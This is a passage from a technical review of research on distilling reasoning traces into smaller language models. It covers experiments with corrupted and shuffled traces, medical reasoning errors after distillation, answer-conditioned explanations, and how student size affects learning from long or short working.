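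In *Position*, some of the same researchers go further and argue that calling this text "reasoning" is misleading (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026). Their most striking evidence comes from small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps taken by a standard search algorithm called A\*, and the resulting path. When the researchers paired every maze with the search record from a different maze, the models still found paths with high accuracy. Accuracy dropped only when they mismatched some records and not others. They suggest that a model needs a consistent pattern to fit, even if the pattern is meaningless. However, these models learned from a search program and had no prior training on language, so the result is only indirect evidence about distillation.

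### Order and content in long traces

Mathematics is a harder test because the student usually has to write out its working to reach the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 4,618 traces from QwQ, an early reasoning model, and then on damaged versions of those traces. The table shows the student's average score on four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and how much of the gain from intact traces it kept.

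| Training traces | Average | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | |
| Intact | 66.3 | 100% |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| Half of the digits randomised | 64.2 | 78% |
| 70% of the digits randomised | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 | none |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
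| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5 | none |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 | none |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The part about structure is well supported. The part about content is overstated, because they compare the losses with the whole score and not with what training had added. Intact traces added only 9.6 points, so traces with wrong answers cost a third of the gain, and randomising 70% of the digits cost nearly half. (One problem on the smallest test moves the average by 0.8 points, so small differences mean little.)

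Random digits are also a milder form of damage than they seem. If the researchers replace a share $c$ of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears in a given place with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = (1 - c) + \frac{c}{10}$$

while each wrong digit appears with probability $c/10$. With 70% of the digits randomised, the right one turns up 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7% of the time. A student that learns to predict the likeliest digit can therefore still learn correct arithmetic. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely and there is nothing left to learn, which would explain why accuracy holds up at 70% and collapses at 100%. The experiment shows that students can average out random noise. It doesn't show that they can do without correct content.

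Traces with wrong final answers also helped Yu and colleagues' student models. These traces may be useful for a similar reason, since most of their steps can still be sound.

Shuffling does more harm because it breaks the link between one step and the next. After training on fully shuffled traces, the student began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to cases and calculations it had never introduced. Students trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used 45 times as many of these words as the untrained model but scored lower than it did, so copying the phrases of careful reasoning is evidently not enough to raise scores. The student also learns how steps follow from one another, and it picks up a disordered sequence just as readily as an orderly one.

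Kambhampati and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their view, because students improved after training on traces full of false arithmetic. The results with replaced steps count against that view, because a student trained on steps from other problems scored 12 points lower than before training, even though each step made sense on its own. The maze models may have coped with swapped records because each record was still a complete and orderly search, or because they could find the path without one.

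Those who favour training on reasoning can therefore reply that coherence matters whenever the student has to write its working first. Even Wadhwa and colleagues' students failed when they learned to write jumbled rationales before answering. Ma and colleagues trained three students with between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The students scored 30% to 75% after training on full traces but only 4% to 6% after training on final answers. They needed to write out steps, but this doesn't show that they learned those steps from the teacher. They may already have known how to work through a problem, and answer-only training may have taught them to stop doing so.

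Tests that leave the right answer in place can also make the working look less important than it is. Wadhwa et al. and Bhambri et al. always trained their students on correct answers, so the students could learn from those answers even if the rest of the text was wrong or irrelevant. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises a similar problem for studies that damage a chain of reasoning and then ask a model to answer from it. If the last line still gives the right answer, the model can copy that answer. The paper therefore compares all four combinations of right or wrong working with a right or wrong final line.

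### Better answers, worse steps

All of these experiments changed the training text. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) left it intact and examined what the student wrote after training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to training questions from MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams. The student then answered each of 1,273 test questions 64 times, and the researchers took its most common answer to each.

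The audit of the reasoning covered one response per question, split into steps. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step separately as correct, wrong or uncertain. It was given the question, the right answer and that one step, and was told to judge only the medical facts and ignore tone. The error rates below exclude uncertain steps.

| Measure | Before distillation | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
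| Accuracy, commonest of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Steps judged wrong | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| The same, on questions answered correctly both before and after | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Steps judged wrong when the judge did not see the answer | 28.8% | 46.2% | – |
| Steps a clinical expert judged wrong | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The student's answers improved but its reasoning steps got worse, even on questions it got right both times. The number of wrong steps rose by about a third, from 3,117 to 4,113, while the number of correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058. The error rate rose more because the student wrote fewer correct steps than because it made more mistakes, which makes the result a little less alarming. Still, the average number of wrong steps per response rose from about 2.4 to 3.2, and responses got shorter.

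The clinician's audit matters because a language model may not be a reliable judge of medicine. The clinician reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them, and most of the flagged steps contained real medical errors. One person's review of 150 steps is too little to establish exact error rates, but the models ranked in the same order. Other judging models also found error rates 8 to 14 percentage points higher after distillation. The student's wording would have given readers little warning, because it used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before.

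The base model's 64 attempts at each question help explain how accuracy rose by nearly ten points while the reasoning got worse. Distillation corrected the majority answer on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the right option had been the base model's second most common answer. It corrected only seven of the 48 questions on which the base model had never chosen the right option. On 40 questions it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

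A small shift in votes can change many majority answers. If a student gives 30 votes to a wrong option and 26 to the right one, moving three votes reverses the result. Across the whole test, the right option's average share rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, which was enough to raise majority accuracy by twice as much. The student seems to have learned little new medicine and mostly to have become better at choosing among answers that were already getting some of its votes.

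To test whether the student chose its answer first and then wrote steps to support it, Jiang and colleagues interrupted its responses after each step and asked for an answer. Before any reasoning, the base model assigned its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, while the distilled student assigned its own 0.64. The student also settled on an answer slightly later than the base model did. This suggests that the steps probably had some influence on the answer, despite their errors.

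The pattern is much weaker outside medicine. On GSM8K, accuracy barely changed, from 92.4% to 92.6%, and step errors rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The teacher's steps on GSM8K were also worse than the base model's, with 8.8% wrong, and the same was true on a sample of harder mathematics problems. The student was therefore partly copying less accurate steps. On ARC-Challenge, the school-science test, the overall error rate fell slightly.

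The researchers think this happens because checking the answer to a medical question tests very little of the reasoning. A student can misstate why a drug works and still choose the right drug. In arithmetic, a calculation error usually makes the final answer wrong, so training on solutions with correct answers filters out more of the bad steps. The problem also arises only if the student is able enough to write like an expert without knowing what the expert knows. Mistral-7B started with only 48.6% accuracy, and training raised that to 67.6% while reducing step errors from 56.5% to 49.1%. Larger Qwen3 students had the same problem as the 8-billion-parameter one, but less severely.

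Gudibande and colleagues' student models also copied a confident style without the facts. Jiang and colleagues' student, however, improved on exams, so someone who looked only at its scores would not notice a problem.

### Explanations written backwards

Jiang and colleagues' teacher solved the questions itself. Many developers instead show the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, so that every explanation ends correctly, even for problems the teacher can't solve. The explanation may then be a post-hoc rationalisation. The teacher generates its explanation $r$ from $P(r \mid q, a)$, given both the question $q$ and the answer $a$, whereas the student has to generate its own from the question alone, using $P(r \mid q)$.

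In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from training on solutions written with the answer shown. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems both with the answer hidden and with it shown, and the researchers kept only the solutions with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned the same model on each set.

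| How the model wrote its training solutions | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 95.2 |
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, with a request to reason towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

On AIME, a harder competition, the student trained on backwards solutions scored 44.4%, compared with 71.7% for the one trained on ordinary solutions. Filtering for correct answers can't prevent this, because every solution in both sets passed the filter. The drop came mainly from the request to reason towards the answer, since seeing the answer without that request lowered the score by only about a point.

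With that request, 47% of the solutions stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 27% when the answer was hidden. Training on only these early-answer solutions lowered the MATH-500 score to 64.2%, while training on the rest lowered it only to 86.2%. The student learned to state an answer early, even when it wasn't shown one. It also wrote more than the other student and ran out of room more often, failing to answer 7.4% of problems compared with 0.4%. Its scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science were no lower.

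This is strong evidence that a student learns more from a trace than just the final answer, since the two sets had the same correct answers and differed only in how the model reached them. But the student was learning from itself, so training could improve it only a little and could make it much worse. For weaker students, backwards explanations can still be better than none, as they were for Magister and colleagues' T5 models. Lee and colleagues likewise found that a model with room to improve lost only part of its gain.

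Telling the teacher to keep quiet about the answer is not a good remedy. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much a visible answer steers the writing of a trace $R$. Their score is the average fall in the model's uncertainty about each next token when it can see the answer:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

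Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, it used slightly fewer words from the answer, but its dependence on the answer rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on a rescaled version of this measure. They attribute the rise to the model having to keep track of an answer to avoid giving it away. Dependence fell to 33.3 when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "plan" or "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in.

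Peng and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B's score on AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on backwards traces, and recovered only to 44.2% with the best version of their outline method. Most of that fall may be due to the training questions, which came from a chat website and included little competition mathematics. The researchers did not report an AIME score for a student trained on ordinary traces for the same questions. They did make a similar comparison on open-ended chat, where the student trained on ordinary traces scored 45.2 and the one trained on backwards traces scored 44.0. Because the AIME result lacks such a comparison, Lee and colleagues' experiment is the cleaner test.

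It may be safer to show the teacher the correct answer only when its own attempt has failed. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), which compares several ways of producing traces, this improved the student, but asking the teacher to explain a given answer every time made the student worse.

### What "transferring reasoning" can mean

The disagreement is partly about words. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the text before an answer as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. On this view, an addition $PA$ to a task $T$ is useful if

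$$P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) > P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T)\big)$$

where $\text{Sol}$ means that the model's output solves the task. Nothing in this definition requires the text to be true, or even readable. If transferring reasoning means only that training on the teacher's working leads to more right answers, it plainly happens, but it can happen with scrambled words.

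In a more demanding sense, learning the reasoning means learning to work through a problem so that each step prepares for the next. There is good evidence for this in mathematics, where students fail if their training traces are out of order or argue backwards from the answer. The students probably had much of this ability already, since Li and colleagues' student needed fewer than 5,000 traces, and Jiang and colleagues' student mostly came to favour answers it was already giving. The teacher's text seems to show the student how to organise and use what it knows, which is also how Yu and colleagues interpret their results.

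The student's statements may still be false. Their accuracy depends on what the student knows and on whether a false step would lead to a wrong answer in training. A developer who intends to show the reasoning to users, or to train another model on it, has to check the steps as well as the answers.

In the strongest sense, learning the reasoning means that the student comes to compute answers the way the teacher does. None of these experiments tests this, because they compare only texts and scores.

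## Does a richer trace help every student?

After training on the same teacher's medical solutions, Qwen3-8B wrote less accurate reasoning steps and Mistral-7B wrote more accurate ones. The effect of a trace therefore depends on the student as well as the text. The Orca 2 team made a similar argument in 2023 about choosing a method for a small model. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by training students of many sizes on longer, shorter or edited versions of the same solutions.

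### Long working and small students

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* compared ten student models on two kinds of worked solutions. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model of the same size, wrote short ones. The researchers kept only the problems that both teachers got right.

One problem is to find the sum of the positive odd divisors of 60. The long solution lists all twelve divisors, crosses out the even ones, adds 1, 3, 5 and 15 to get 24, and confirms the total by a second method. The short one drops the factors of 2 and adds the four divisors of 15. It has fewer steps, but the student has to see why dropping the factors of 2 works.

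The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests. The solutions in the last column came instead from two chat models, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 3 billion.

| Student | Long working | Short working | Difference | Large teacher minus small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −0.8 |
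| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +4.3 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

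Long reasoning traces gave worse results for every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer and better results for every larger one. The researchers call this the small model learnability gap.

The average gives a 30-problem test the same weight as tests with hundreds of problems, so some of these differences depend on very few answers. About three-quarters of the 32-billion-parameter student's advantage from long reasoning traces comes from two competitions with a total of 70 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's losses are harder to attribute to chance, because it also scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K.

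The evidence against large teachers is much weaker. Five problems in one competition account for most of the smallest student's 3.5-point deficit. In repeat comparisons with pairs of teachers from the Gemma and Llama families, that student's deficit was under a point each time.

The researchers suspect that small students know too little mathematics to follow long working. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size, which supports this. Base models had larger gaps than instruction-tuned ones. In the 3-billion-parameter student the researchers examined, the tokens whose ranking changed most after training were words like "wait" and "But", so the student had at least picked up the style.

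*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the teachers. Reinforcement learning optimises a reasoning model to solve problems, not to write solutions that a small model can learn from. When the model abandons a failed step, the step stays in the text and can still cause errors in the reasoning that follows.

### Mixing long and short working

The proposed remedy is to train on both kinds of solution, with one long solution for every four short ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9 with this mix, compared with 40.3 with long solutions alone and 43.4 with short ones alone. Llama-3.2-3B improved less, averaging 35.1 with the mix, compared with 32.5 with long solutions and 33.1 with short ones. Mixing solutions from the large and small chat models in the same ratio gave the Qwen student an average of 45.8, about six points more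 than either teacher's solutions alone.

The student trained on a mix of long and short working averaged 1,249 tokens per response, against 3,385 for the student trained on long working and 576 for the one trained on short working. In one example, the long-working student repeated itself endlessly and the short-working student got the answer wrong. The mixed student tried a second approach, introduced with "Alternatively", and got it right. A few long solutions may be enough to teach a student to try another approach, while the short ones may keep it from doing so endlessly.

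The 2.5-point gain over short working is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers appear to have chosen the ratio by comparing scores on the same five tests.

Bare answers can replace the short solutions. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, three students with 3 to 4 billion parameters trained on 1,024 reasoning traces in each round, followed by 256 one-token answers. With traces chosen at random, they averaged 55.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 52.5% for students trained on traces alone. The answers added less than 0.01% to the tokens the students learned to predict. The researchers included the answers to preserve the students' ability to answer without reasoning, and were surprised by how much they helped.

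### The missing baseline

All of these comparisons are between trained students. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran the experiment with the original data and settings and added the untrained students' scores. In most cases, the student had scored better before training, so the comparison of long and short working was largely between students that training had made worse.

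The learnability gap is still real, since long solutions did more damage to the small students. But most of these students would have done best without training on either kind of solution. All of them were instruction-tuned models that could already do mathematics, and fine-tuning on a few thousand solutions may have harmed that ability more than it helped.

Kajitsuka and colleagues found suggestive evidence for this. Students whose weights were updated fewer times had smaller drops in their scores on a test of 500 MATH problems. They also report that one remedy from earlier work looked effective largely because its settings reduced the number of updates. Anyone testing a mixture of long and short solutions should check whether fewer updates explain any apparent benefit.

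Kajitsuka and colleagues also object to keeping only the problems that both teachers solved. Doing so is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the text, but it discards the hard problems that only the stronger teacher can solve, which are a good reason to choose that teacher. In their own experiments, they kept every correct solution and used 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students.

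When they compared QwQ with the chat model, training helped on ten of these tasks. The learnability gap predicts that the smallest students will learn more from the short working, and that this advantage will shrink for larger students. That happened on only two of the ten. The gap was more common when they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, appearing in eight of 11 tasks. These results hardly refute the learnability gap. Their narrower claim is that when one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's.

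The reason seems to be the number of examples. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave both students the same problems. The students had gained from seeing more solved problems, not from better explanations of them. (Each task had only about 100 test questions, and the researchers ran most experiments once.)

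*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still lists the original finding among the results that earlier research has established about small students.

### More long working can repair the damage

The amount of training data explains part of the disagreement. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models on 8,000 to 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to math problems. Training on 8,000 solutions lowered accuracy in every model family. Even Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 50% to 45%, and Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy.

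With more data, all but the smallest students recovered. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its starting score after 16,000 solutions and reached 66% after 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly above its starting score after 32,000. The smallest students were still below theirs after 220,000 solutions, with Qwen2.5-0.5B down from 14% to 11% and Gemma-3-1B down from 24% to 15%. *Small Models Struggle* used at most 7,500 problems, close to the amount at which scores were lowest, so it could not show how a small student would do with more.

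Luo and colleagues think that a student first copies the surface of long working. After 8,000 solutions, the share of the Qwen students' responses that paused to reconsider rose from under 5% to about 75%, and these responses were some 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. Longer working gives a weak student more chances to go wrong. If it makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$ and never corrects one, the chance that $n$ steps are all right is

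$$P(\text{all right}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of making no errors is 90% over ten steps but only 37% over a hundred. A good reasoner can recover by catching its mistakes, which is the purpose of pauses such as "wait". A student that has learned to write "wait" without learning to check its work takes the extra steps but doesn't catch its mistakes.

The researchers tested this without the complications of real mathematics by giving the models arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations. After training on 8,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30% and its responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. With more training data, accuracy recovered and responses became shorter.

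Luo and colleagues' experiment shows that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can eventually benefit from long traces. It does not show that long traces are the best use of 32,000 problems, because it did not include students trained on equal amounts of short traces.

A strong student can also do well with a weak teacher. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Before this training, the student scored 60.2% on MATH and the teacher 59.0%. After training on the teacher's correct solutions, the student scored 79.0%, close to the 80.2% it reached when trained directly with reinforcement learning.

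Yuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that well-formed reasoning matters more in a teacher than size or accuracy. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, the same student reached just 69.2%, and its score fell to 52.0% when they left in that teacher's wrong solutions.

### Measuring what the trace adds

None of these experiments says how much a student gains from the trace itself. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, give that quantity a definition, which they call teaching utility. In slightly simplified notation, it is

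$$U = M_{\mathcal{P}}\big(\text{Train}(c;\pi)\big) - M_{\mathcal{P}}\big(\text{Train}(c_{\varnothing};\pi)\big)$$

Here $c$ is a set of questions with traces and answers, and $c_{\varnothing}$ is the same set with the traces deleted. $\pi$ is the training recipe, and $M_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the trained student's score on a test $\mathcal{P}$. The students trained on $c$ and $c_{\varnothing}$ must start from the same weights and see the same questions the same number of times. Utility depends on the student and the test, so a trace can have positive utility on one test and negative utility on another.

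The researchers studied questions whose answers combine facts from several supplied paragraphs, some of them irrelevant. A question might ask whether the directors of two films share a nationality. Their method, ReDiST, builds traces from the student's own attempts:

1. The student writes four drafts for each question. A frozen copy of the student reads them, and the method keeps the draft that makes the right answer most likely, preferring drafts that reached that answer.
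2. A teacher, Qwen3-14B, improves the draft. If the draft was wrong, the teacher also sees the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.
3. The frozen copy reads the teacher's versions along with the draft. The method keeps those from which it recovers the right answer, and picks the one that makes that answer most likely.

Qwen3-8B trained on questions from MuSiQue, the source task. The researchers then tested it on MuSiQue and on benchmarks it had not trained on.

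| Training | Questions used | MuSiQue (source) | 2Wiki (transfer) | HotpotQA (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 4,000 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct traces, unedited | 1,466 | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Student's best drafts, unedited | 3,691 | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| ReDiST's edited traces | 3,691 | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

On the source task, answer-only training does nearly as well as ReDiST and far better than training on the student's own traces. But it lowered the student's score on 2Wiki, while ReDiST raised it by 17 points. On QuALITY, a test of reading long documents, answer-only training lowered the score by ten points and ReDiST raised it by nearly two.

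The difference of −13.6 on the source task between the third row and the second reflects the whole training recipe, not just the use of unedited traces. The answer-only student trained on all 4,000 questions, while the student given unedited traces trained only on the 1,466 it could already answer. Since every run processed about 8,000 examples, the first student saw each question twice and the second saw each of its easier questions more than five times. In the fourth row, where nearly all the questions had drafts, unedited traces came within a point of answer-only training, which suggests that much of the gap came from this difference in questions and repetition.

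ReDiST's own lead has a similar problem. Each repaired trace appears four times in its training data, so questions that the student first got wrong make up about 60% of the examples. An answer-only student trained as heavily on those questions might also have done better. A matched control would repeat the same questions as often and remove only the traces.

A cleaner comparison uses the same ReDiST training examples and changes only which tokens count towards the loss. When every token counted equally, the student scored 59.2 on MuSiQue, the source task, and 65.2 on 2Wiki, the transfer test. When only the answers counted, it scored 57.3 and 41.7. Learning to write the traces therefore helped a little on the source task and much more on the transfer test.

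### Does answer-only training always hurt transfer?

The 3.7-point fall on 2Wiki is small for a test of 1,000 questions, and it depends on the student and the source. On the same test, answer-only training lowered the scores of two Gemma students by 15 and 19 points but raised Qwen3-4B's score from 22.5 to 44.0.

When Li and colleagues swapped the datasets and trained Qwen3-8B on 2Wiki, training on answers alone raised its MuSiQue score from 34.2 to 48.2, while training on the student's own unedited traces raised it only to 38.7. Gains from answers alone can therefore transfer, and can transfer better than gains from traces, though ReDiST again did best, with 53.6. The student's score on reading long documents fell again, from 62.3% to 53.7% with answers alone.

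Another test suggests what made the edited traces useful. When the teacher wrote a fresh explanation without seeing the student's draft, the 2Wiki score fell from 68.6 to 48.3, below the score for unedited drafts, even though a frozen copy of the student still screened the explanations. This is the paper's strongest evidence for fitting the text to the student. Edits to drafts that were already correct changed about 1% of the tokens, while repairs changed about 30%.

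In the second, the researchers left wrong drafts unrepaired but kept the correct final answers. This lowered scores by 0.7 points on MuSiQue and 6.0 on 2Wiki. Earlier experiments with wrong or shuffled traces mostly tested students on the kind of question they had trained on, so those experiments may have missed some of the harm.

The largest editor did not produce the highest-scoring student. Training on traces edited by Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than the student, led to a 2Wiki score of 64.8, compared with 62.4 for traces edited by a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, even though the Gemma model repaired slightly more of the wrong drafts. Text from a teacher in the student's own model family may be easier for the student to predict, though another Gemma model did better than Qwen3-4B.

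### Cutting a trace short

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) tested traces on a very different task. A web agent operates a website to complete a request, such as finding the most recent pending order in a shop's administration panel. At each step it sees the page, writes reasoning, then clicks or types.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 2,322 such tasks in a way that an automated judge accepted, and Qwen3.5-9B trained on the records. The researchers then repeated the training with the reasoning shortened or removed, leaving the actions unchanged. These are the success rates on 381 test tasks:

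| Reasoning in the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |
| Untrained student | 31.0% |

The 7.9-point difference between the first two rows, or 30 tasks, comes close to teaching utility as Li and colleagues define it, because the tasks and actions stayed the same. Training on the actions alone led to only ten more solved tasks than no training.

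Truncating the reasoning was worse than removing it entirely. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to break off mid-thought. Truncation also removed the end of the reasoning, which was probably often the part that led to the action, so the student may have learned to act without finishing its reasoning.

The teacher's settings mattered even more. When the researchers let Gemini think for longer, its student succeeded on only 24.4% of tasks, well below the untrained model. Gemini's visible reasoning did not get longer. Lù and Reddy suspect that Gemini did more of its thinking in hidden reasoning and wrote down a summary, which gave the student less to learn from. Gemini also completed fewer of the training tasks with the larger thinking budget, so worse examples may also have hurt the student.

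### Length, completeness and fit

"Short" means different things in the web result and in the finding that small students learn better from short working, so the two need not conflict. Gemini's full reasoning averaged about 1,000 characters per step, or roughly 250 tokens, which is less than half the average response length of the mathematics student trained on *short* working. The web experiment shows only that incomplete reasoning does harm, and a short text can still be complete, like the solution that adds the divisors of 15.

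The same distinction helps explain a result in *Recursive Offline Distillation*, where students did slightly better when overlong traces were cut to their first 8,192 characters. That limit is eight times the length of Gemini's full reasoning, so many of the cut traces probably still contained a usable argument.

Fit means something different in each experiment. In mathematics it meant choosing between two teachers' finished solutions, ReDiST started from the student's own words, and Lù and Reddy used a teacher that wrote concisely. The tests also differ. Outside mathematics, as with the medical exams, a student can often reach the right answer without sound reasoning, so a good trace may help only on unfamiliar questions.

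Small students can also benefit from richer traces. Gemma4-E2B, the smallest of the four students Li and colleagues trained, scored 55.9 on MuSiQue and 62.2 on 2Wiki with ReDiST, compared with 51.4 and 36.8 with answers alone. Lù and Reddy's 2-billion-parameter web agent improved from 3.1% to 9.2% after training with full reasoning, but they did not train an agent that small without the reasoning, so the gain may have come mostly from training on the actions.

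## How much of the gap do full reasoning traces close?

GPT-4's explanations usually went directly from the question to the answer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, also write out their failed attempts, checks and corrections. A student trained on these traces gets examples of what to do when a first idea doesn't work. Several providers show only summaries of the traces, so much of the research uses models that display them in full, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ.

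The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how its model came to write this way. The company trained a large base model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer. In one example, the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squared both sides, expanded the result into a fourth-degree equation in $x$, broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. A tidy explanation would go straight to treating $a$ as the unknown, which makes the equation easy to factor.

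On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Giving GPT-4o more attempts doesn't make up the difference, because separate attempts can't build on one another. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the four Qwen students and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without text from R1.

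| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

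DeepSeek's largest Qwen student came within about seven points of its teacher on AIME with a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but trailed it by 16 points on both programming and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is the most informative part of the experiment because both 32-billion-parameter models came from the same Qwen2.5 family. The model trained on R1's outputs scored 26 points higher on AIME than the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is cheaper for small models, but that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. These conclusions seem right, though the student's low cost leaves out what DeepSeek had already spent on the teacher. A model of this size could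 also score higher than the reinforcement-learning model's 47.0 without R1's help. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose developers credited its performance to reinforcement learning, scored 79.5 on the same competition two months later, according to *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

Did R1's students learn to solve new problems, or only to solve more reliably the ones they could already solve sometimes? Researchers test this by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

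$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only made a model more reliable, its base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student stayed well above its base model even as the number of attempts increased. The paper concludes that distillation introduced new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

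This is better evidence of new ability than the medical experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which the student mostly came to favour answers it was already giving. But a single long trace can contain several tries at a problem, so even with equal numbers of attempts, some of the student's lead may come from making more tries within each one.

### The gap closed by phi-4-reasoning

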